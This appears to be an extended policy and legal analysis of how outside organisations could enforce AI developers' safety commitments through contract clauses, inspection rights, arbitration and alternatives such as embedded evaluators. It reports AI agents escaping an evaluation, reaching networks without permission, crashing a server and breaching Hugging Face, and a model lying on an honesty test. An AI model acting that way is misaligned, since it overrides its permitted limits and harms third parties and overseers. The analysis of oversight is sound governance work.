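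Developers' own safety policies have similar faults. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Companies often used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and left unclear who would make the final decision. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that standards from older industries may be harsh on a young one, but they calculate that a company could score 54 percent just by copying its competitors' best practices.

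### Fixing the procedure and leaving the judgement open

Tallarita's objection to detailed contracts still applies: nobody can settle future safety judgements in advance, and a contract that tried to would be a "contractual straitjacket".

He is right about the judgements themselves, but a contract can fix how and when the company makes them. An airline cannot foresee every storm, but it can require its pilots to carry a minimum reserve of fuel. A developer can agree to show named people the test results before a release, and to stop work after certain events until someone independent has examined the cause. Neither promise requires anyone to predict which future models will be safe.

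Someone must still decide whether a stopping point has been reached, and developers have disputed even apparently clear ones. Brittney Gallagher describes several cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies. In one, xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. The words "any model, whatever its purpose" would have ruled out that argument.

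OpenAI made a similar argument about the coding model that drew a complaint under California's SB 53 in February 2026. It had rated the model "High" for cyber capability, and its policy required safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intends. According to Gallagher, OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. The policy mentions such autonomy in its description of the risk, but not as a condition for requiring safeguards. That favours the critics, but OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the safeguards were meant only for the risk described beside them.

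It also matters who measures whether the developer has reached a stopping point. Holden Karnofsky, the former OpenAI director who later helped design Anthropic's safety policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a different finding could have forced an expensive slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. A stopping point that depends on an observable event, such as an AI agent reaching a forbidden network, leaves less room for such pressure than one that depends on the company's assessment of its own model.

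A judge could not apply the capability limits OpenAI recently proposed for the industry unless an independent tester had access to the company's internal code. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

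### How developers' promises shrink

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once contained the strongest pause pledge of any major developer. Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a certain capability and the company lacked the matching safeguards. It dropped this commitment in version 3.0, published in February 2026. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". An outside organisation with a contract to enforce "Anthropic's published policy, as amended" would have lost its right to enforce the pledge the day version 3.0 replaced the earlier policy.

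Anthropic had written a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk levels but no binding measures attached to them.

OpenAI did much the same in May 2026. It already had a voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI. Not for Private Gain calls the new document "watered-down". OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

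| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (for SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| A model at the highest capability level | OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | No automatic halt, but OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if OpenAI never releases them | Covers mainly released models, and internal ones "in some cases" |
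| Outside testers | OpenAI will use them if it thinks a model warrants it and suitable testers are available | OpenAI "may" ask for their input |
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Penalty for a breach | None directly under SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation |

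The critics are right about the halt and about internal models. The two documents differ less on outside testers than the critics suggest, because both let OpenAI decide whether to use them. The newer document covers more harms, adding smaller disasters and harmful manipulation, but requires OpenAI to do less about them.

Even the halt required by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a gap, because the company could end it by writing its own list of safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, gave a model the company's highest cyber rating, "Critical", for the first time. The framework required a halt until OpenAI had specified safeguards for that level. OpenAI had paused some of the work in August, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, and had begun rewriting the framework. But it restarted its largest training run on 28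 August and gave the model its new rating before finishing the rewrite. Not for Private Gain complains that OpenAI improvised the safeguards instead of setting standards in advance. OpenAI could answer that it specified them in its announcement. The framework does not settle where OpenAI must publish the safeguards or which outsider must find them adequate.

The penalties are too small to make up for this vagueness. A $1 million fine is one 730,000th of the $730 billion valuation that Gallagher cites for OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. Duties to publish are easier to check. In September, the Midas Project said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

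### Whether enforceability makes companies promise less

Both companies wrote weaker documents for SB 53 than they had written voluntarily. This suggests that they promise less when someone can penalise them, but a company also has little reason to put more in a statutory document than the statute requires, and nobody knows what either would have published without the law. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge when the law did not cover it, and gave competition as the reason. Companies can therefore weaken voluntary promises without any threat of a lawsuit.

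Developers also still choose when to slow down. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has paused training and held back a model to meet its safety standards. Anthropic delayed the early training of new models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Each company decided when to stop and when to resume, so an outsider had nothing to enforce.

Companies are probably more careful about what they sign when a court can enforce it. That caution is a loss if it removes promises they would have kept, but a narrow promise that a company must keep can be worth more than a broad one that it can delete. The caution has less effect if someone else sets the minimum. Gallagher compares the present arrangement with American accounting, where an independent board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. She also reports the view of Dean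 Ball, a policy analyst, that AI changes too quickly for legislators to write good technical standards. Developers could avoid that problem by negotiating a joint agreement with outside experts, modelled on the Bangladesh Accord.

### Rules for changing a commitment

Developers sometimes need to change their safety rules, because tests become obsolete and new dangers appear. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework requires it to publish its reasons for a material change within 30 days after making it, the same deadline as in SB 53. OpenAI must also present such changes to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", but does not need the committee's approval. A developer with only these duties could weaken a rule, release a model the next day and publish its reasons four weeks later.

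An agreement with an outside organisation could use stricter rules:

- The parties attach a dated copy of the commitment, so that editing the company's website does not change it.
- The developer can strengthen a term immediately, but must give 60 days' notice and obtain the organisation's consent before weakening one.
- If the organisation refuses, an arbitrator can allow the change if the new term protects the public at least as well.
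- No weakening takes effect during an incident or a dispute, or applies to a model already in training.

The arbitrator prevents the organisation from blocking sensible updates. The last rule stops a developer from changing a limit because a particular model is about to exceed it.

Developers will also want an exception for when a competitor acts recklessly. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must rigorously confirm the facts, find that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are reasonable, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. An agreement could keep the exception and let the arbitrator decide whether the conditions are met.

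### Notice and inspection

A right to notice requires the developer to report certain events without being asked. A right of inspection lets the organisation check whether the report is complete. A judge can enforce the inspection right quite easily, because ordering a company to hand over a given day's alerts is much simpler than deciding whether its model is safe.

The organisation must be able to choose which period to inspect. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Their 91-page analysis was not meant to cover the warning signs in May and June. OpenAI described some of those signs in its own report, but an outsider would have had to trust the company's choice of which to include.

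An inspection clause should therefore list the records, such as alerts, activity logs, test plans and the notes of whoever decided to continue, and require the developer to preserve them. The developer will reasonably worry about leaks, particularly of security weaknesses, so it could let two named examiners read the records on its premises and report only their conclusions to the organisation. The examiners would need permission to use the records in arbitration, with the sensitive parts sealed, because otherwise the records would be of little use in enforcing the commitment.

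### Remedies and how long they take

If the developer does not comply, the organisation can ask for several remedies. The times below are rough and assume that the organisation's lawyers have already prepared most of the papers.

| Remedy | Effect | Realistic time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | Stops an act for a few days or weeks | One to five days | The judge has seen little evidence |
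| Preliminary injunction | Stops an act until trial | Two or three weeks at best, often months | The plaintiff may have to put up a large sum as security |
| Expedited arbitration | Lets a private judge order a pause or a restart | Five days if the contract requires it | A court must enforce the order if the developer refuses to comply |
| Declaration | Settles what a term means or whether the developer broke it | Several months or more | Orders nobody to stop |
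| Removal of directors | Replaces those responsible | Days if the organisation holds the power, months if it must persuade a court | The new directors must still act |
| Agreed damages | Makes the developer pay a fixed sum | Months or more, if it disputes the debt | A rich company may prefer to pay |

To get a preliminary injunction in federal court, a plaintiff must show that she will probably win, that she will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours her, and that the order would serve the public interest (*Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, 2008). Delaware's test is similar. California's courts weigh the chance of success against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, so a strong showing on one can partly make up for a weaker one on the other.

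A safety organisation may struggle to prove irreparable harm, because the disaster it fears would mostly hurt other people. The contract can help by stating that a breach would cause such harm. In *Martin Marietta Materials v. Vulcan Materials* (2012), two companies had exchanged secrets under a contract stating that money would not be an adequate remedy for a breach. Delaware's Supreme Court held that this term was enough to show irreparable harm, and upheld an order delaying one company's hostile bid for the other by four months.

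The trial court in that case moved quickly, but still took about five months to decide after the first filing. Musk asked for an injunction against OpenAI on 29 November 2024, and the judge refused it 95 days later, on 4 March 2025. Temporary orders are faster. In California, a plaintiff must normally notify the other side by 10 a.m. the court day before asking for one. If the judge grants the order without notice to the developer, the court must normally hold a fuller hearing within 15 days, or 22 for good cause.

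The judge may also require the plaintiff to put up security to cover the developer's losses if the order turns out to be a mistake. If a delay costs $500 million, the security could be far more than a charity can afford. The contract should set a small amount for the security, though the judge might not be bound by it.

Arbitration can be faster if the parties prepare for it. Under International Chamber of Commerce rules, an emergency arbitrator has 15 days to decide after receiving the file. A safety contract could name three arbitrators in advance, require that one always be available, and give that arbitrator five days to decide.

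A court may reject agreed damages as a penalty unless they are a reasonable estimate of the loss. A judge would therefore be suspicious of a $100 million charge for a late notice, and more likely to accept a daily sum that covers the cost of an independent investigation.

### An illustrative clause

The following illustrative clause does not come from a real agreement. It covers only the danger of an AI agent reaching a network it has no permission to use.

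1. **Trigger.** This clause applies when an employee, contractor or automated monitor records evidence that gives reasonable grounds to suspect that an agent in training or testing has used a network, computer or account outside its written test plan. It applies whether the network belongs to the developer or to someone else.
2. **Pause.** Within one hour, the head of safety must stop the affected run and every other run in the same test environment.
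3. **Notice.** Within 24 hours of the trigger, the head of safety must tell the organisation in writing when the event occurred, which runs it affected and what the developer has done. An unfinished investigation does not excuse a late notice.
4. **Records.** The developer must preserve all alerts, logs and decision notes from the previous 60 days, and must let the organisation's two examiners inspect them within 72 hours of the notice.
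5. **Restart.** The developer may restart a paused run only after both examiners confirm in writing that it has closed the route and is monitoring the run, or after an arbitrator permits the restart.
6. **Disputes.** The arbitrator must decide within five days of a request, and the pause continues until then. The parties agree that a breach would cause irreparable harm and that a court may enforce the pause.

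The trigger is suspected unauthorised access, because a company that had to prove the access first could spend the important days investigating. The clause also does not let staff decide that an event is too minor to report. It stops one test environment for a limited time and gives the developer a quick way to appeal, so a Delaware court is more likely to accept it than a veto over every release.

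### The clause applied to the Hugging Face incident

On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents in a cyber evaluation. The staff on duty decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

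| Date in 2026 | What happened | What outsiders knew | What the clause would have required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Staff investigate an alert and let the evaluation continue | Nothing | A pause within an hour, and notice by 28 June, 13 days before the attack |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server | Nothing | If staff had missed the earlier trigger, notice by 5 July, 6 days before the attack |
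| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cyber evaluations | Nothing | Approval from the examiners or an arbitrator, with 4 days left |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an intruder | A new pause and notice, if the runs had restarted |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was responsible | The public learns of it 5 days after it began | The organisation would already have had notice for 18 days |
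| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public learns the source 10 days after the attack began | The organisation would already have had notice for 23 days |

Without the clause, an outside organisation had no time to act before the attack. The first public sign was the 16 July disclosure described in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face itself took ten days to learn who had attacked it (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*).

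With the clause, the organisation would have had 13 days, nine of them court days after excluding weekends and the 3 July closure for Independence Day. That is enough time for a temporary order or a five-day arbitration. An arbitrator with 15 days, starting on Monday 29 June, could have ruled as late as 14 July, after the attack had ended. A judge who took as long as the one who heard Musk's request would have ruled on 2 October. SB 53 normally requires companies to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Even if the alert of 27 June had counted as one, OpenAI could have waited until 12 July to report it, in the middle of the attack.

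This count assumes that OpenAI's staff would have recognised the trigger on 27 June. The evidence that day concerned movement through the network, so a clause limited to unauthorised internet access might not clearly have applied. The wider wording might also have applied sooner, since Axios reports that an OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission about a month earlier, roughly six weeks before the attack.

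The pause would have mattered more than the notice. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its improved monitoring, the system raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face (Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). If that had been the first warning, a notice sent at the 24-hour deadline would have left the organisation little more than six hours before the breach. OpenAI can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, so a one-hour deadline is not technically demanding. In June, however, OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on these evaluations.

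A pause might also have ended too soon. After a separate incident in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A pause of that length beginning on 27 June would have ended on 8 July, three days before the attack. The clause therefore makes a restart depend on conditions instead of a fixed number of days. OpenAI evidently thought its early July repair was good enough to resume work, and the examiners might still have agreed. But they would have been more likely to notice that monitoring was missing, because the clause requires them to confirm that it is in place.

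The main drawback would be false alarms. If the clause had applied to each of the more than 80 losses of control that California's lawsuit describes, OpenAI would have had to stop work dozens of times, and the organisation would have had to read dozens of reports, most of them probably about harmless events. The parties could agree on a lighter procedure for minor cases, but staff might use it for serious ones, since those who let the evaluation continue on 27 June apparently thought the case was minor. OpenAI has since written that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight", while the California Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

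## Whether outside organisations should hold this power, and the alternatives

The clause above would let a private group stop work at a company it does not own. Critics doubt that anyone outside a company should have this power, and developers and officials have suggested other ways of checking what happens inside companies.

### Guardians who answer to nobody

The most developed case against giving outside organisations this power is *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), by Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter. They examine companies that take investors' money and then let self-appointed "guardians" decide how much profit to give up for a mission. They know of only three: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most critics of such companies expect guardians to do too little because the need for money wears them down, but Fried and Reiter think guardians may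 also do too much. They call guardians "agents without principals" and argue that no pay scheme can reward them for something as open-ended as benefiting society.

When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give nine of the eleven seats on the subsidiary's board to independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors oversaw the social mission and the brand, while Unilever ran the business. For two decades the two sides kept their quarrels private. In July 2021 the directors, who objected to sales in the West Bank, had the company announce that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. A year later Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Fried and Reiter call this "double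 trouble", since the directors had harmed investors and got the opposite of what they wanted. They see the same pattern in OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman, after which several safety-minded researchers left to start possible competitors.

Two failures are limited evidence for a theory, and the first is less clear than it looks. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement. But Unilever published disappointing results in the same week, and the headline of the article they cite attributes the fall to commodity prices. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

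Suppose Fried and Reiter are right about the danger of unaccountable guardians, and safety organisations choose four of a developer's seven directors. Those directors are accountable to the organisations, which can dismiss a reckless one. But Fried and Reiter define accountability as investors' power to replace the guardians, and these investors could not replace the organisations. If the organisations' boards choose their own successors, those boards are unaccountable too. The critique therefore applies almost in full to an outside majority, and to a broad veto. It has little force against a single outside director, who cannot override anyone.

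It also loses much of its force against a right to sue, because the organisation must persuade a judge before the company has to do anything. The directors of Ben & Jerry's needed no judge's approval for the 2021 announcement. When they went to court in 2022 to block the transfer to the licensee, a federal judge in New York refused an injunction because they had not shown irreparable harm. In 2024 an arbitrator upheld Unilever's refusal to fund two organisations that their chair had picked. (The merger agreement had stated that a breach would cause irreparable harm. Delaware's Supreme Court gave such a term more weight in *Martin Marietta*, so a safety organisation should care which court will hear its case.)

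Litigation still gave the directors leverage. To settle the 2022 suit, Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to humanitarian groups that the chair would select in consultation with Unilever. It later promised to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from Palestinian farmers, or on direct help for them. Fried and Reiter call this leverage "hold-up power". An AI developer facing an expensive delay might also pay to settle a case. An agreement that creates a right to sue should therefore forbid payments to the organisation or to causes it favours, and require the parties to publish every settlement.

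Fried and Reiter prefer guardians whom a large majority of shareholders can remove, an arrangement they found at Anthropic and call a "kill switch". They doubt that investors would use it if humanity were really in danger. That is optimistic, because investors would lose money from a delay and might not believe in the danger. A compromise would let a large majority of shareholders dismiss the organisation but have the attorney general choose its replacement, so that enforcement would continue after investors removed a reckless enforcer.

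### Who chooses the organisations and who pays them

The unions that enforced the Bangladesh Accord had members who worked in factories. Most safety organisations have donors and staff but no members, and their concerns are narrower than the public's. A group founded to prevent human extinction might hold back a model that would help doctors, and might care little about discrimination or lost jobs. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but no such group can claim to speak for everyone.

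Whether someone represents humanity matters a great deal for a director, who votes on everything, but less for an organisation that enforces a promise the developer has already written down. A group that sues over a missing test report does not need to represent humanity, just as a Proposition 65 plaintiff does not need to represent everyone who might read the warning label. But the group decides which breaches to pursue, so the developer should not be the only one who chooses it. The attorney general could keep a list of qualified groups with different concerns, each serving a fixed term.

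Ties of money and staff are harder to remove, because many of the people who understand these systems have worked for the companies that build them. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Commercial ties can be even closer. When Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator (an outsider who examines a developer's safety practices from inside the company), the two already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of its evaluators, for more than $5 billion, according to a report relayed in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Safety organisations may also receive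 some of the shares that Anthropic's employees have pledged to charity, and would then gain when the share price rises.

An enforcer that banned developers' former employees would lose much of its expertise, since these people know which records exist and what to ask. Restricting financial ties is more practical. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. An organisation with a right to sue could also refuse gifts of a developer's stock and keep a developer's former employees off cases about that developer for two years.

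Somebody else would then have to pay. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said of evaluators, "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money." A levy on every developer, distributed by an independent fund, would solve most of this problem, but creating one would take a joint agreement or a statute.

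### Rivals in court and silence in the boardroom

A competitor could use a lawsuit to delay a rival's product. Musk ran a competing developer when he sued OpenAI, and California's attorney general refused to let him sue in the state's name. A rival that wanted to hide its role could pay a safety organisation's lawyers instead. The agreement could require the organisation to name its funders before it sues, ban money from competitors, and make the organisation pay the developer's costs if an arbitrator finds bad faith. Narrow promises also help, because a plaintiff with bad motives can only make the developer do what it agreed to do. Some suits by rivals may still inform the public. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies mission-driven organisations, said that Musk's trial "laid bare" the contrast between OpenAI's mission and the pressure from its investors (Tufts Now's *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public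 Interest Lose Too?* (2026)).

If one of seven directors comes from an outside organisation with the right to sue, the other six also have a reason to settle hard questions by telephone before the meeting and to write less down. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Delaware Court of Chancery explained that a board can form a special committee without a dissenting director, and can withhold its lawyers' advice from her once she and the company are clearly adversaries. The organisation's director could therefore lose access to the information she most needed just as a dispute began.

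Employees may also become more guarded. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues "are afraid to speak". He has a grievance and was reporting what others told him, but staff who believed, even mistakenly, that they could be dismissed for how they communicate with evaluators would be less candid.

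ICANN's rule, which keeps directors out of the community's decisions about suing, would reduce the other directors' suspicion but not end it, because they would still know who had nominated their colleague. It would be safer to give the seat and the right to sue to different organisations, and to let the organisation that can sue get its evidence through an inspection clause instead of from the director. This is less simple than the original proposal, but a nominee whom the other directors distrusted would learn little anyway.

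### Delay, cost and judges' knowledge

A mistaken order can do harm. If a judge orders a three-month delay to a model that would have found security flaws, attackers have three more months to exploit them. The science of testing may not help the judge much. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is "very difficult" to know what test results show outside the test settings, and Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said of tests on systems with several agents, "It's a mess" (NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026)).

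Good outside work also takes a lot of time. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI's offices. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers" (Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)). An organisation that wanted to prove in court why the agents in the attack behaved as they did would need far more time.

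Judges already decide patent and drug cases with the help of expert witnesses, and they can appoint experts of their own. This works less well when experts in the field disagree about testing methods. Commitments like the illustrative clause avoid most of this difficulty, because a judge has to decide only whether the developer sent a notice or stopped a run. Such a dispute is also much cheaper than one over whether a model is safe. Technical questions, such as whether a repair is good enough, can go to an arbitrator with the right training.

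### One developer bound while others race

Fried and Reiter argue that if only one or two companies have guardians, "unguarded" firms will rush to take the profitable opportunities those companies give up. A developer that holds back a dangerous model for six months may let a less careful competitor take the lead, and its engineers may leave and continue the project elsewhere. Anthropic gave much the same reason when it dropped its pause pledge in February.

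This objection is more serious the more a promise would set the company back. Stopping one test environment for a few days after an agent escapes delays little work and may spare the company a lawsuit, so a competitor gains almost nothing by refusing to do the same. A developer that promises to stop all development at a certain capability could lose its position in the market, and no plaintiff could use that promise to stop other developers. The objection is right about limits that severe, which have to bind every leading developer through a joint agreement or a law.

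### The alternatives compared

The other arrangements differ in what outsiders can see, what they can decide and whether they can go to court.

| Arrangement | Do outsiders see inside? | Can they decide? | Can they go to court? | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board seat and right to sue | Yes, through a director and an inspection clause | One vote, or a veto over listed decisions | Yes | Proposal |
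| Gadinis's standard for judges | Only through evidence in a lawsuit | No | Only if they already have standing | Proposal |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Only what Meta shows them | Yes, on individual posts | No | Operating since 2020, for content only |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, within agreed limits | No | Only over their own contracts | Agreements signed at OpenAI, first evaluator named at Anthropic |
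| White House accord | Through an auditor | No | No | Signed, voluntary |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Through tests of models | Possibly, if a law requires developers to pass | No such right announced | Planned, as of September |
| Public licensing | The regulator would | The regulator would | The regulator could, and others if the law allowed it | No federal licence |

### A standard for judges

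Courts usually defer to directors because they presume good faith, as in a 1924 Delaware case cited in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule* (Helleringer and Möslein, 2025). In *Musk vs. Altman* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis proposes that judges instead look for "a process worthy of the stakes", under a "social business judgment standard". A company would need safety policies and senior officers who are accountable when a model crosses a capability threshold. It would also have to audit its own compliance and report the results to an independent, expert committee of the board.

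On 27 June 2026 OpenAI's staff let a suspicious evaluation continue. A judge applying this standard to that decision could ask whether a policy told staff when to stop, which senior officer was responsible, and whether the Safety and Security Committee later received an audit. She would not have to decide how dangerous the agents were. Gadinis points out that courts already ask whether a board took its job seriously when it sold a company, so they would be used to questions like these.

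Gadinis's standard would help a judge decide a case but would not give anyone new standing to sue. A company could also keep thorough records and still make careless decisions. Fan and Nguyen, in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), propose amending corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee, the kind Gadinis has in mind. Unless outsiders chose some of its members, the committee would be no more independent than the rest of the board.

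### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has let an outside body overrule it since 2020. Users can appeal to the Oversight Board when Meta removes a post or leaves one up, and Meta must follow the board's decision about that post unless doing so would break the law. Meta, then called Facebook, chose the first four co-chairs, who helped choose the other members. It put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the board and added $150 million in 2022, so it cannot take the money back after a ruling it dislikes.

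The board has been willing to disagree with the company. In its first five rulings, in January 2021, it overturned four of Facebook's decisions. That May it upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's account but told Facebook it could not leave the penalty open-ended. Facebook then set the suspension at two years.

Meta does not have to follow the Oversight Board's wider recommendations. In 2023 the board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta took down the video but refused to suspend the accounts. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board complained three months later that Meta had acted hastily, but it could not reverse the changes.

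The board has also depended on Meta for information. In 2021, soon after The Wall Street Journal exposed a Facebook programme that gave prominent users special treatment, the board said the company had not been fully forthcoming about it.

An AI developer could give a similar board binding power over individual releases and protect its funding in the same way. The board would also need a right to inspect records, which Meta's lacks, and somebody would need the right to sue if the developer ignored a ruling. It would also have to work faster than Meta's board, which normally has 90 days to decide a case, though it can handle urgent ones sooner. Restoring a post after 90 days undoes some of the damage, but withdrawing a model would come too late if others had already copied its weights.

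### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But on 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decided what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports.

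On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will put six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

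Apollo's terms are the most detailed of those thezvi quotes. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI also selects which staff Apollo may interview, and in many cases it approves who is on the assessors' teams, as Mother Jones complains.

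thezvi welcomes the assessments but concludes that they fall well short of the access Altman promised. None of the four, he notes, will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. An organisation with a right to sue would want to know that before anything else. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so later agreements may go further.

Embedded evaluators can get information much faster than litigants. OpenAI signed these agreements about nine weeks after Altman's promise, and the evaluators will see training records that Musk could not have obtained in that time. But if the evaluators find a danger, they can only report it, and OpenAI does not have to renew their agreements. A developer could strengthen the arrangement by promising a separate organisation that it will act on certain findings within a fixed time, and letting that organisation sue if the developer breaks the promise.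 The evaluators could then stay out of court, which might make employees more willing to talk to them.

### The White House accord and the standards authority

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. They promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". These steps are voluntary, and Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC. The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI said its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). But no outside organisation can enforce those commitments. At most, a company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor might face a state deception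 claim like the one Bonta has brought against OpenAI.

In July Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards authority modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American brokers under federal supervision. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, AI companies would fund the body, but most of its board would be independent. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

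OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). By the end of the month, the three companies reportedly planned to create it themselves as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, after first seeking federal oversight (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

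FINRA can discipline brokers because federal law requires most firms that deal with the public to join it. It can fine a member or expel it, and an expelled firm loses most of its business. An authority that AI developers could leave at will would have much less power over them.

Outsiders would also need a way to complain. American courts generally do not let private parties sue over a breach of FINRA's rules, but a customer can force a broker into arbitration. The new authority could similarly let qualified safety organisations bring arbitration claims against any member. All members would then face the same risk, which would partly answer the objection about racing. But the developers are designing the authority, and nothing they have announced suggests they want this.

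### Public licensing

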